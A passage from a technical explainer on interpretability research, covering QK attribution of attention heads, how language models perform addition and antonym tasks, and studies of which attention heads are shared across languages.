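Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the model's default output language, even though the features in the middle of the model are multilingual. The shared "say large" features raised the English words "large" and "big" more directly than their French or Chinese counterparts, which depended more on extra features for saying a word in a particular language. Features for an English opening quotation mark also helped produce "large" by suppressing other features that would have suppressed it in English.

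Other models show some of the same structure. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different shares of English text. It reports that when 90% of the training text was English, the Arabic circuit for the opposite of "men" lacked a group of features about men and women, and the model got the answer wrong. Adding the missing group corrected the answer.

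In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B with nine languages and six adjectives. They traced individual *neurons*, the units inside an MLP layer, instead of training a transcoder. They found hundreds of neurons that tracked the language, and tens that tracked the word ("hot") or the scale it belongs to (temperature). They found no single neuron for "antonym" that was active throughout, though they did find one for "capital" in a task about state capitals. The operation may be spread over many neurons in Llama, or it may differ from adjective to adjective. Their method may also have missed it, because they too held attention fixed.

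### What fixed attention hides

In the French graph, the link from "opposite" to "large" was crucial, and it seemed to work by changing where heads attend, which an attribution graph can't show. Lindsey and colleagues called this a kind of counterexample to their own method. The graph showed the operand but left out much of what the operation did.

The Aunt Sally graph has the same gap, since its strong edge from "Sally" to the output doesn't explain the choice of position. To fill the gap, Kamath and colleagues developed *QK attribution*, which explains an attention score by pairs of features. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at the two positions as sums of features:

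$$x_q = \sum_i f_i\, u_i + r_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j g_j\, v_j + r_k$$

Here $f_i$ and $g_j$ are activations, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of the features. The remainders $r_q$ and $r_k$ contain a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. Putting both sums into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, (u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j) + \text{terms with } r_q \text{ or } r_k$$

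Each term in the double sum belongs to one query feature and one key feature. In the toy head from the first section, the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt" contributes 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, and all other pairs contribute nothing. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort them by the size of their contribution and examine the largest.

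They also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. A path between distant layers can pass through many combinations of heads, so they place features at every layer and trace only from one layer to the next. Each head then contributes to an edge its attention weight times what its OV circuit passes on.

### "Aunt Sally" again

Claude 3.5 Haiku used a less general mechanism than textbook induction, which matches the exact word. Its early heads matched "first name" features at "Sally" with features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr". Its later heads attended to names of any kind, and especially to names of aunts and uncles.

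Exact matching also occurs. When the text mentioned "Aunt Mary Sue" and then broke off after a second "Aunt Mary", features for "Mary" in the query interacted with features for "the token after Mary" in the key. Features for the name of an aunt or uncle also interacted with each other. There was little interaction across the two pairs, so a matrix of these contributions would have large entries mainly on its diagonal, and its rank would be at least 2. The model therefore reached "Sue" by using two rules in parallel, a narrow one about relatives and one about repeated words.

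To test the account, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that mattered most for copying "Sally" and reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in those heads' QK circuits. The OV circuits could still have passed on the name. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so these features affected where the heads attended.

This required changing roughly 3–10% of all heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts doing so. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many changes. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small compensated for ablated heads in a similar way.

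In their preliminary notes *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also suggest that heads are often the wrong unit. They trained features that describe what attention moves. Restricting each feature to one head usually required two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. They also found some evidence that where information moves is linked to what moves. If so, dividing attention into QK and OV questions is useful but somewhat artificial.

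### Antonyms, multiple choice and checking answers

QK attribution also filled the gap in the French antonym graph. A limited set of heads performed the step from "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" affected these heads through the query, and adjective features through the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features in the query, the model began to predict "petit" itself, or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect.

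The swap from antonym to synonym removed the antonym features as well as adding synonym features. Suppressing "opposite" alone is enough to produce synonyms, so some of the swap's effect may have come from switching off one operation, after which the model defaults to repeating the meaning it was given.

In a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph showed only that the model had copied the letter "B". QK attribution showed that the heads attended to features meaning "correct answer", which were active at 1945. The bias gave the heads some constant tendency to do this, and signs of a multiple-choice question strengthened it. Kamath and colleagues then lowered the "correct answer" features at B and raised them at A or C, which changed the model's answer. The letter is the operand here, and the heads select it by a property that could belong to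 any answer. Error terms hid the earlier steps, so it remained unclear how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Kamath and colleagues also do not expect these heads to play only this role on ordinary text.

Another set of heads handled both colors and arithmetic. When the model had to say whether a banana is yellow, *concordance heads* attended from "yellow" to "banana". If the text called the banana red, *discordance heads* attended from "red" to "banana" instead. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the query changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". Kamath and colleagues found no clear signs in either case that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the one given. "Check whether these two things go together" is a good candidate for an operation that holds across operands, although Kamath and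 colleagues tested few kinds of statement.

QK attribution explains one attention score at a time, but a head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers its scores on other tokens, and researchers still have to look for such effects by hand. The method also leaves out positional information, which matters for induction. A text could mention two aunts, for example, and the early heads would then have to find the nearest title.

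Newer tools make the analysis easier. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to use fewer attention connections. On ten graphs, 90% of the attention effects could be explained with about one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions as in the original model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention.

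### Separate parts or separate inputs?

The swaps show that the model represents the operation, the operand and the language in features that researchers can change one at a time. It doesn't follow that a single procedure for taking opposites works on whatever word it receives. A table could pass the same tests:

| Operation | Operand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| antonym | small | large |
| antonym | hot | cold |
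| synonym | small | little |

Changing "antonym" to "synonym" selects the third row instead of the first, and changing "small" to "hot" selects the second. Each swap works even though the table contains no general rule, because the operation and the operand are both inputs to the same lookup.

The QK results go somewhat further. "Opposite" influences where certain heads attend, while "small" supplies what they transform, so the two words play different roles in the computation. But the heads' OV circuits could still contain separate entries for "small" and "hot", and nobody has shown that they reverse the meaning of adjectives in general. The swaps covered two operands, and the French experiment only one. It would help to test many more adjectives, and to change the operation and operand together to see whether the effects combine.

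For now, I think the antonym study establishes that the features are separable, but only suggests that the model has separate parts. A table covering thousands of adjectives would be large, so some shared transformation seems more likely, but this inference rests on the table's size and not on an experimental result. A table for arithmetic can be much smaller, and researchers have found something that looks like one.

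### Addition by lookup

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it seems to use two routes at once. In the approximate route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the last-digit route, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to one for sums ending in 5. Together, these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The graph for that longer conversation contained the same lookup features as before.

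Adding last digits is the best case for a content-level explanation. The feature for 6 and 9 doesn't apply to 7 and 8, even though that sum also ends in 5. A table of last digits needs only 100 entries, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, so a model can easily store it. If a model works this way, "it added the numbers" just summarises the table, and the entry for 6 and 9 explains more about a sum with those last digits.

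The same feature also became active on texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a badly scanned table of astronomical measurements, in which the model had to predict the minute at which a measurement ended. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the answer was 45 (6 + 39). Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

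The entry therefore applies to specific digits but can be used in a wide range of contexts. It can also serve as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promoted the answer "9" but also contributed to a later step that produced 27. Earlier parts of the model must determine that the text requires addition and which numbers to add, and Lindsey and colleagues don't know how they do this. If we say only that the model looked up 6 and 9, we omit that it can reuse the entry, and if we say only that it added, we omit how it found the last digit.

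### From heuristics to rotations

The idea that models add using many small rules is older than these graphs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, including Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. A few attention heads each copied a number or the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from the middle of the model onwards produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for most of the performance.

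Many of these neurons followed a recognisable pattern. One neuron became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of the numbers in that range. Other patterns depended on whether a number was even or on its last digit. Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to such patterns and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", something between a general algorithm and memorised answers. Removing the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that matched it by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less.

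About 45% of the important neurons for each of the four arithmetic operators were unique to that operator. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the patterns themselves, and counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with a pattern exceeded 60%. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model. Narrow neurons could also be parts of a more regular procedure that isn't visible in any single neuron.

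Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a procedure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. The first two had also been in the 2024 study. These models represent a number $a$ partly as a position on several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Together with the straight line for $a$ itself, the circles form a kind of helix. On the circle with $T = 10$, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same direction as 180, the position of 5. This matches the result in the lookup table, but the rule needs no special entry for 6 and 9.

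To check that GPT-J used these circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its vector for a number with the closest helix, which has only nine components. This raised the logit of the right sum by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector and 6.13 for a standard compression of the same size. The helix worked less well than that compression when the task was to divide by 5 and round down or to multiply by 1.5, so it isn't a complete account of how the model represents numbers.

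A joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups suggests how the two accounts of addition might fit together. As Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues explain, transcoders learn to preserve information but not geometry, so they can "shatter" a circle into separate features for different combinations of numbers. Each graph also covers a single text, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The method is therefore biased towards content-level descriptions, and finding lookup features in a graph doesn't prove that the model contains a lookup table.

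There is also no reason to expect every model to use circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when models learn addition from scratch and each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the training method influences which kind of representation the models learn.

### One addition for numbers, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for a shared operation. It examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle of twelve and could move six steps around that circle.

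Patching between tasks supports this. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the part of the model's vector that carries the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". In the other direction, patching from the question about August into an ordinary sum tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114. Patches from sums into questions about months, weekdays and hours worked at least 40% of the time. Patches from months into sums gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large.

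The same 28 neurons in layer 18 carry out much of this addition for all the tasks. They are about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP layer, but removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues kept these 28 and removed all the others in the layer, accuracy was still 86%.

One of these neurons can fairly be called a heuristic, but the group it belongs to performs addition. In the questions about time, the neuron combines two readings. One is high when the starting number is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number to be added leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On its own, the neuron can therefore look like a table entry. But it also pushes the output in one direction on the circle with period 5. The other neurons for that period add their own pushes, and the total points to the right remainder.

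Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the circles in ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the sum in questions about months. As with the antonyms, the steering had to be unusually strong, with the circles set to ten times their normal size. This suggests that these features are not the whole mechanism. The study also covers only one model and only questions that require addition.

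This study can, however, separate the operation from the steps around it when the model makes a mistake, which the antonym swaps could not. Llama often fails on questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?". When Feucht and colleagues patched from month questions it had answered wrongly into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the number back into a month.

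## The same task in different languages: which heads are shared

Llama used the same neurons to add numbers and months, although the words were different. Translating a text into another language changes nearly every token, and sometimes the script, but not the task. A head that carries out a general operation, such as copying whichever name occurs only once, should therefore matter for that task in both English and Chinese, while a head that works only with English names should matter only in English.

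Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same but Different*, ran one of the first direct tests of whether languages share heads. They gave BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the IOI task in English and in a Chinese translation. The model preferred the right name in all of the English texts and 95% of the Chinese ones. For 50 texts in each language, they recorded how often each head's contribution to the residual stream passed a threshold. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese.

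However, the frequencies for English IOI also correlated at 0.48 with those for an unrelated English task, putting verbs into the past tense. Many heads active in both English tasks were also active in Chinese IOI, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these heads are useful for many tasks. The correlation of 0.72 therefore overstates how much of the IOI mechanism the two languages share. Their second test is more convincing. They used patching and the checks from the original IOI study to work out what the heads did, and most of the important heads had the same role in both languages, such as S-inhibition head or name mover.

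### Separately trained models

A multilingual model might use the same heads for two languages only because it learned both at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-2 small, trained on English text, with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of weights. Head numbers don't correspond between separately trained models, so only the heads' roles can match.

GPT-2 small and CPM both detect the repeated name, reduce attention to it and copy the other name. But GPT-2 small also has *negative name movers*, heads that lower the logits of names. CPM instead has a *copy suppression head*, which lowers the logit of the repeated name. This head gets its information from the duplicate-token heads without going through the S-inhibition heads.

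The two models therefore seem to run the same abstract algorithm using different parts. The closeness of the match depends on the test. Sun and Toneva's comparison of internal representations clearly separated GPT-2 models from Pythia models on IOI, and it might separate GPT-2 from CPM too. CPM was also less reliable, preferring the right name in 84.5% of texts, versus 99.5% for GPT-2 small.

### A step that only English needs

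Chinese verbs don't change with tense. After "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", the next word in English should be "walked", while the Chinese version repeats the same verb. Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions in Qwen2-0.5B.

Three heads in layer 21 promoted the verb in both languages. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the correct verb's rank among possible next tokens fell by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. These heads also promoted synonyms and antonyms of the verb, so they resemble the concept heads of larger models.

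Two heads in layer 19 favoured past-tense words, and at least one of them was often active in English but not in Chinese. Removing both hardly affected the rank of the right answer in English, but present-tense verbs rose by 83 places, so these heads seem to help suppress the wrong form. Removing the last few MLP layers had a larger effect. The share of English texts in which the right word was the model's top prediction fell from 58% to 18%, while the share for Chinese only fell from 25% to 24%. So Qwen used the same heads to find the verb in both languages, and the English ending came mainly from the MLP layers.

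### Verb endings in 29 languages

With only two languages, it is hard to tell whether sharing depends on the languages or on what they require. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 languages in six models from five families, using subject–verb agreement in the present tense, as in "I speak" but "he speaks". In 24 of the languages, the verb changes with the subject in the cases tested. It doesn't change in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and in English it changes only for "he", "she" and "it".

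Each text had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into the language being tested. The clean and corrupted texts differed only in the pronoun. Gidi and colleagues kept only verbs that the model conjugated correctly and, in languages with changing endings, only those whose two forms differed only in the last token. They inserted one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured the effect in two ways.

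*Target-logit recovery* is the average rise in the logit of the right token $y$ over $n$ texts:

$$M_{\text{target}}(\ell,h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(L^{(i)}_{\text{patched}}(y_i) - L^{(i)}_{\text{corrupted}}(y_i)\Bigr)$$

Here $h$ is the head, $\ell$ its layer and $L$ the logit. *Minimal-pair recovery* instead uses $\Delta$, the average gap between the logits of the right ending and the competing one:

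$$M_{\text{pair}}(\ell,h) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}} + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means that the patch restored none of the contrast, and 1 means that it restored all of it.

Suppose the clean text is the Spanish "yo meto" (I put) and the corrupted text is "tú metes" (you put), with the endings "o" and "es" as separate tokens. The gap, which is the logit of "o" minus the logit of "es", is 4 in the clean run. In the corrupted run, the logits are 6 for "o" and 10 for "es", so the gap is −4. If patching a head changes these logits to 7 and 9, its target-logit recovery is 1 and its minimal-pair recovery is (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.25. A head that raised both logits by 1 would have the same target-logit recovery but a minimal-pair recovery of 0.

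In Swedish, the right word is "talar" for every pronoun, so there is no contrast to restore and only the first measure applies. That measure shows whether a patch brings back the model's original confidence in "talar".

For each language and model, these scores form a map with one number per head. Gidi and colleagues ignored the signs and correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. Among languages with changing endings, the average correlation for minimal-pair recovery was 0.59, over more than 11,600 comparisons. It ranged from 0.50 for restoring "we" in place of "they" to 0.69 for restoring "you" in place of "I". The similarity extended beyond closely related languages, but the correlations varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

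The maps were less similar for target-logit recovery. Similarity was much lower still between a language with changing endings and one without, and it was also low between two languages without them. Gidi and colleagues conclude that models share heads when the languages require the same grammatical operation. But if changing the pronoun barely affects the verb, the map may consist mostly of small incidental effects, which we wouldn't expect to match any other map. The low figures therefore don't show that the models use a different mechanism for agreement in Swedish.

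English is the most informative case because it allows a comparison within one language. In all six models, the English maps were more similar to those of the 24 languages when the contrast involved "he speaks" than when both forms were "speak". The increase was large in Gemma-2-9B and BLOOM-7B1 and small in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Differences in script or in the amount of training text can't explain it, because both conditions are in English.

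### What the shared agreement heads attend to

Gidi and colleagues also took the 20 highest-scoring heads in each condition and measured where they attended just before the ending. In languages with changing endings, these heads gave about 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. When a head was in the top 20 for two languages, its attention profiles in those languages had an average similarity of about 0.93.

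The similarity of 0.93 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a profile has only three numbers, the shares of attention on the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else, and "everything else" usually gets most of the attention. By cosine similarity, a common way to compare such lists, even the average profiles of the two language groups would score 0.98, although Gidi and colleagues describe them as clearly different. A comparison with unrelated heads would show whether 0.93 is unusually high. Ignoring the signs of the patching scores can also overstate the overlap, since a head that promoted the right ending in Polish and suppressed it in Turkish would count as shared.

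The format of the texts limits the result further. The pronoun always appears, and in most of the languages it comes directly before the verb. But Spanish and Polish speakers often leave the pronoun out, and in ordinary sentences the subject may be many words away from the verb. The opening words also resemble a grammar book, so they could prompt the model to recall a memorised table of verb forms. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that the heads they found may not play the same role in natural text, and that MLP layers may do important work they didn't measure.

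In BLOOM-1.7B, the maps for different languages tended to become more similar between the first thousand training steps and the last checkpoint at 300,000, so the model didn't have a common mechanism from the start. Instruction tuning made no consistent difference in the five models tested.

### Finding a sentence in a long text

Languages should share attention heads for copying from the context more easily than heads for grammar, because copying is the same operation in every language. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. They did this in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans.

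A head scores a point whenever the model writes a token and the head's strongest attention is on the same token in the hidden sentence. Patel and colleagues divide the points by the length of the sentence and call a head a *retrieval head* if its average score is at least 0.01. This threshold is low, since with a sentence of 25 tokens a head qualifies if it averages one point in every four trials.

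| Model | Retrieval heads | Shared by all five languages | Found in only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 of 784 heads | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 183 of 1,024 | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 212 of 1,024 | 41.5% | 25.9% |

Most of the single-language heads in Phi-3.5 were English. Patel and colleagues observe that models trained on more non-English text seem to share more retrieval heads across languages, but they compared only three models, which also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish this.

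They then put the hidden sentence in one language and asked for the answer in another, which rules out literal copying. The heads that attended to the matching word in the original, called *retrieval-transition heads*, were mostly different from the retrieval heads. In Qwen, only 2 of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for English, German and Swahili were also among the top 15 retrieval heads. The retrieval-transition heads were mainly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last few. This division resembles the one between concept heads and token heads. Both groups were fairly consistent across languages, so which heads were used depended more on whether the model was copying or translating than on the language.

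### Translation

A translation has to preserve the meaning of the original and be in the right language. *Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze et al., 2026) separated these requirements by giving models five example translations altered in one of two ways. In the first version, the translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so they no longer showed which language to use. In the second, they were in the right language but unrelated to the original sentences. Patching from the unaltered text then showed which heads carried the missing information.

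For each requirement, only five to ten heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total. They were largely the same across 20 translation directions, all to or from English. The heads for meaning and the heads for language were mostly separate. In Gemma-3-12B, the top 5% of heads for each had a Jaccard index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 0.13. Two sets of 50 heads with this index would have 11 or 12 in common.

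Lasnier and colleagues also averaged the outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group and added them to the residual stream while the model processed a prompt containing only a sentence. The model translated the sentence about as well as it did with explicit instructions. The vectors for meaning worked almost as well in translation directions other than the one they came from. This is stronger evidence of a shared operation than overlap alone, because the same head outputs had the same effect with different languages.

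Translation doesn't seem to require English as one of the two languages. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) tested all 56 directions between eight languages in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. Some heads ranked among the 20 most influential in every direction, and heads that favoured the correct translation in one direction nearly always did so in the others. How well the model answered multiple-choice questions in each of the two languages also predicted much of the translation quality, accounting for 73.9% of the variation in Llama. Adding a term for the combination of languages raised this only to 74.1%, so there is little sign of a special mechanism for any one pair.

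### Heads that matter most for one language

Other studies looked for heads that are specific to one language. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, estimated how much worse a model would predict Wikipedia articles in a given language without each head. They set aside the heads that were important in every language they tested, then called the top 2% for each language *language-specific*. Disabling the Chinese heads in Aya-23-8B raised its perplexity on Chinese from 8.66 to 14.1, while disabling the same number of random heads raised it only to 8.94. Performance in almost every language fell most when they disabled that language's own heads.

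Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, disabled 384 heads in the same model one at a time and tested it on 500 matching questions in English and Hindi. Some heads affected only English, some only Hindi, some both and some neither. This is weak evidence because Naufil set no threshold for noise, so one changed answer out of 500 could be enough to count a head as affecting a language. The study also covers only the last 12 layers, and another language model, GPT-3.5, judged the answers.

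### Do attention heads or MLP layers vary with language?

So far, the heads appear to be largely shared, and the English past tense depended on MLP layers. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *Bridge Routing Heads*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B questions such as "What is the capital of the country of citizenship of Stephen Harper?" in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The model has to work out "Canada" before it can answer "Ottawa". They report that MLP layers behave almost identically across languages while attention varies, and that the heads specific to each language hardly overlap.

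The first claim comes from patching between languages, which means replacing the activation of one layer's MLP or attention block at the last token with the activation from the same question in another language. Repeating this for every layer gave one curve for each of the 20 ordered pairs of languages, and the curves were then correlated with each other.

| What they patched | What they measured | Llama | Qwen |
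|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | change in all the output probabilities | 0.989 | 0.936 |
| MLP | change in the logit of the original answer | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Attention | change in the logit of the original answer | 0.18 | 0.34 |

For the first measure, KL divergence, the attention curves were less alike than the MLP curves. But KL divergence shows only how much the output changed, not whether it moved towards or away from the right answer. For the logit of the original answer, the attention curves were slightly more alike than the MLP curves, which were hardly alike at all.

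The likely reason, which Kim and colleagues suggest, is that late MLP layers push the output towards a word in a particular language. If the model is answering in Korean, inserting an MLP activation from the Spanish run changes its output a great deal, and this happens at similar depths whatever the two languages are. The matching curves therefore don't show that MLP layers are language-neutral. Zhang and colleagues also found language-specific processing in the late MLP layers.

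The claim about heads depends on how Kim and colleagues selected them. They used Liu and colleagues' method to estimate each head's importance $I$ for three kinds of question, and combined the results:

$$\text{BRS}(h) = z(I_{\text{first}}) + z(I_{\text{both}}) - z(I_{\text{second}})$$

The first step is to find Harper's country, the second is to find Canada's capital, and "both" is the full question. The function $z$ puts the three on a common scale. A high score means a head matters when the model has to infer "Canada", but not when the question includes it.

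In Llama, they took the top 10% of heads for each language, or 512, and found that 191 were common to all five languages. They removed these shared heads, then chose the top 4% of the rest for each language other than English. After two more filters, the language-specific sets had a mean Jaccard index of 0.017 in Llama and 0.057 in Qwen. Low overlap was expected, because they had already removed the heads shared by all five languages. It was still higher than chance, since random sets of the same sizes would score only about 0.001 in Llama and 0.004 in Qwen.

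More than a third of the top heads in Llama were common to all five languages. This share depends on the cut-off, which Kim and colleagues adjusted so that the shared heads would make up 3–4% of all heads. Removing the shared heads hurt the model's answers more than removing the language-specific heads, in both models and in all four languages for which they made this comparison.

When Llama had answered a question correctly in English but not in another language, doubling the shared heads' output corrected the answer in 37% to 52% of cases, depending on the language. Doubling the output of random heads corrected about 10%. In Qwen, the range was 12% to 35% for shared heads, compared with about 5% for random heads. The intervention also made a little over a tenth of the originally correct answers wrong.

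Most of the conflict disappears once we compare what each study measured:

| Study | Task | Size of models | What it compared across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | choosing a name, past tense | under 1 billion weights | which heads are active and what removing them does |
| Gidi and colleagues | verb endings | 3–9 billion | which heads restore the ending |
| Patel and colleagues | copying a sentence | 3–8 billion | where heads attend |
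| Kim and colleagues | two-step factual questions | 70–72 billion | patches between languages, and head importance |

All four found a substantial set of shared heads, along with some that mattered more in one language. We can't tell from them whether factual questions involve less sharing than grammar, or large models less than small ones, because the task and model size changed together. Nobody seems to have run both kinds of patching on the same task and model.

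*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) concludes that attention has a disproportionate role in handling several languages. It cites fine-tuning studies in which changing attention helped a model transfer skills between languages more than changing MLP layers did. Attention could have this role even if every language used the same heads.

### How much overlap to expect anyway

Chance can't explain the overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, an average of about 160 of the 784 heads counted as retrieval heads in each language. Five random sets of that size would have less than one head in common on average, but Patel and colleagues found 117 heads shared across all five languages.

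But random sets are too easy a comparison, because some heads are useful for almost everything. Liu and colleagues disabled the heads in Aya-23-8B that were important in every language, about 1% of the total. The average score for the model's summaries fell from 78.5 to 66.2, and some of its output became repetitive or nonsensical. Such heads would appear in nearly any list of important heads, even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

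Patel and colleagues' retrieval-transition heads may include some of the shared heads. When Patel and colleagues masked the top 25 in Llama3.1-8B, its accuracy on maths problems entirely in English fell from 73.2% to 3.6%. Masking 25 random heads lowered it only to 69.2%. The problems required no translation, so these heads do more than map words from one language to another.

Experimenters can reduce this problem by comparing texts that differ only in the relevant respect. In the agreement experiments, a head that helps with any text but ignores the pronoun has the same output in the clean and corrupted runs, so patching it changes nothing. Brinton and colleagues used three controls to check that the heads they identified responded to correct translations and not just to fluent sentences. In one control, neither source sentence matched the translation. The top ten heads in Llama had effects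 about five times as large in the real task as in this control.

Removing these heads also affected tasks other than translation. Removing ten of them lowered translation quality about twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers, but it also made the model worse at telling right from wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language. The effect on grammar judgements was smaller. Comparing against random heads can show that a head contributes to a task, but it can't rule out that the head contributes to other tasks too.

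Overlap also mainly shows where a computation happens. A shared head could do different things in English and Chinese, as one head in the small algebra models did in different texts. The role tests on BLOOM and the transfer of translation vectors make this less likely for those tasks. But a head with the same role in both languages might still contain one set of entries for English tokens and another for Chinese ones. To find out, researchers have to identify the signal the head reads in each language.

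## Inside a shared head: what it reads and whether it does one thing

QK attribution can explain why a head attends to a token, but only with features from trained sparse autoencoders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called ACC++, after "attention-causal communication", which finds signals from the model's own weights and a single run. On the IOI task, it shows what one name mover reads in different sentences and what shared heads read in different languages.

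### From an attention weight to a signal

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small is a name mover. In the text "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", it attends from the last "to" to "Kelly". ACC++ traces the cause of this attention weight in four steps.

1. Split the vector at "to" into the parts that earlier components wrote there. This is exact, because the residual stream is a sum.
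2. Split the head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key.
3. Combine every component with every direction. Each combination is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by how much they raise the attention weight, and remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The second step uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of very simple ones:

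$$W_{QK} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad s_{qk} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, (x_q \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot x_k)$$

Here the head reads direction $u_i$ at the query position and direction $v_i$ at the key position, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. If component $c$ writes the vector $o_c$ at the query position, the candidate made of $c$ and direction $i$ adds $\sigma_i (o_c \cdot u_i)(v_i \cdot x_k)$ to the score. Head 9.9 comes after nine layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP. With the token embedding, that makes 118 components, and multiplying by 64 directions gives 7,552 candidates.

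Because of softmax, a candidate matters only if it raises the score of "Kelly" more than the scores of the other positions. Suppose there are ten positions and four candidates. A adds 3 to the score of "Kelly", B adds 1.5, C adds 0.5, and D adds 2 to every position's score. D adds more to the score of "Kelly" than B does, but it doesn't change the attention weights. Franco and colleagues set the threshold for this task at 2.5 divided by the number of positions, or 0.25 here.

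| Removed so far | Attention to "Kelly" |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.94 |
| A | 0.45 |
| A and B | 0.15 |

The procedure stops after B, so A and B are the signals. Franco and colleagues do the same on the key side, where they remove a candidate from all the key positions at once because the positions compete with each other. They then apply the method to the heads that supplied the signals, and repeat this back through the model to get a circuit for that one text.

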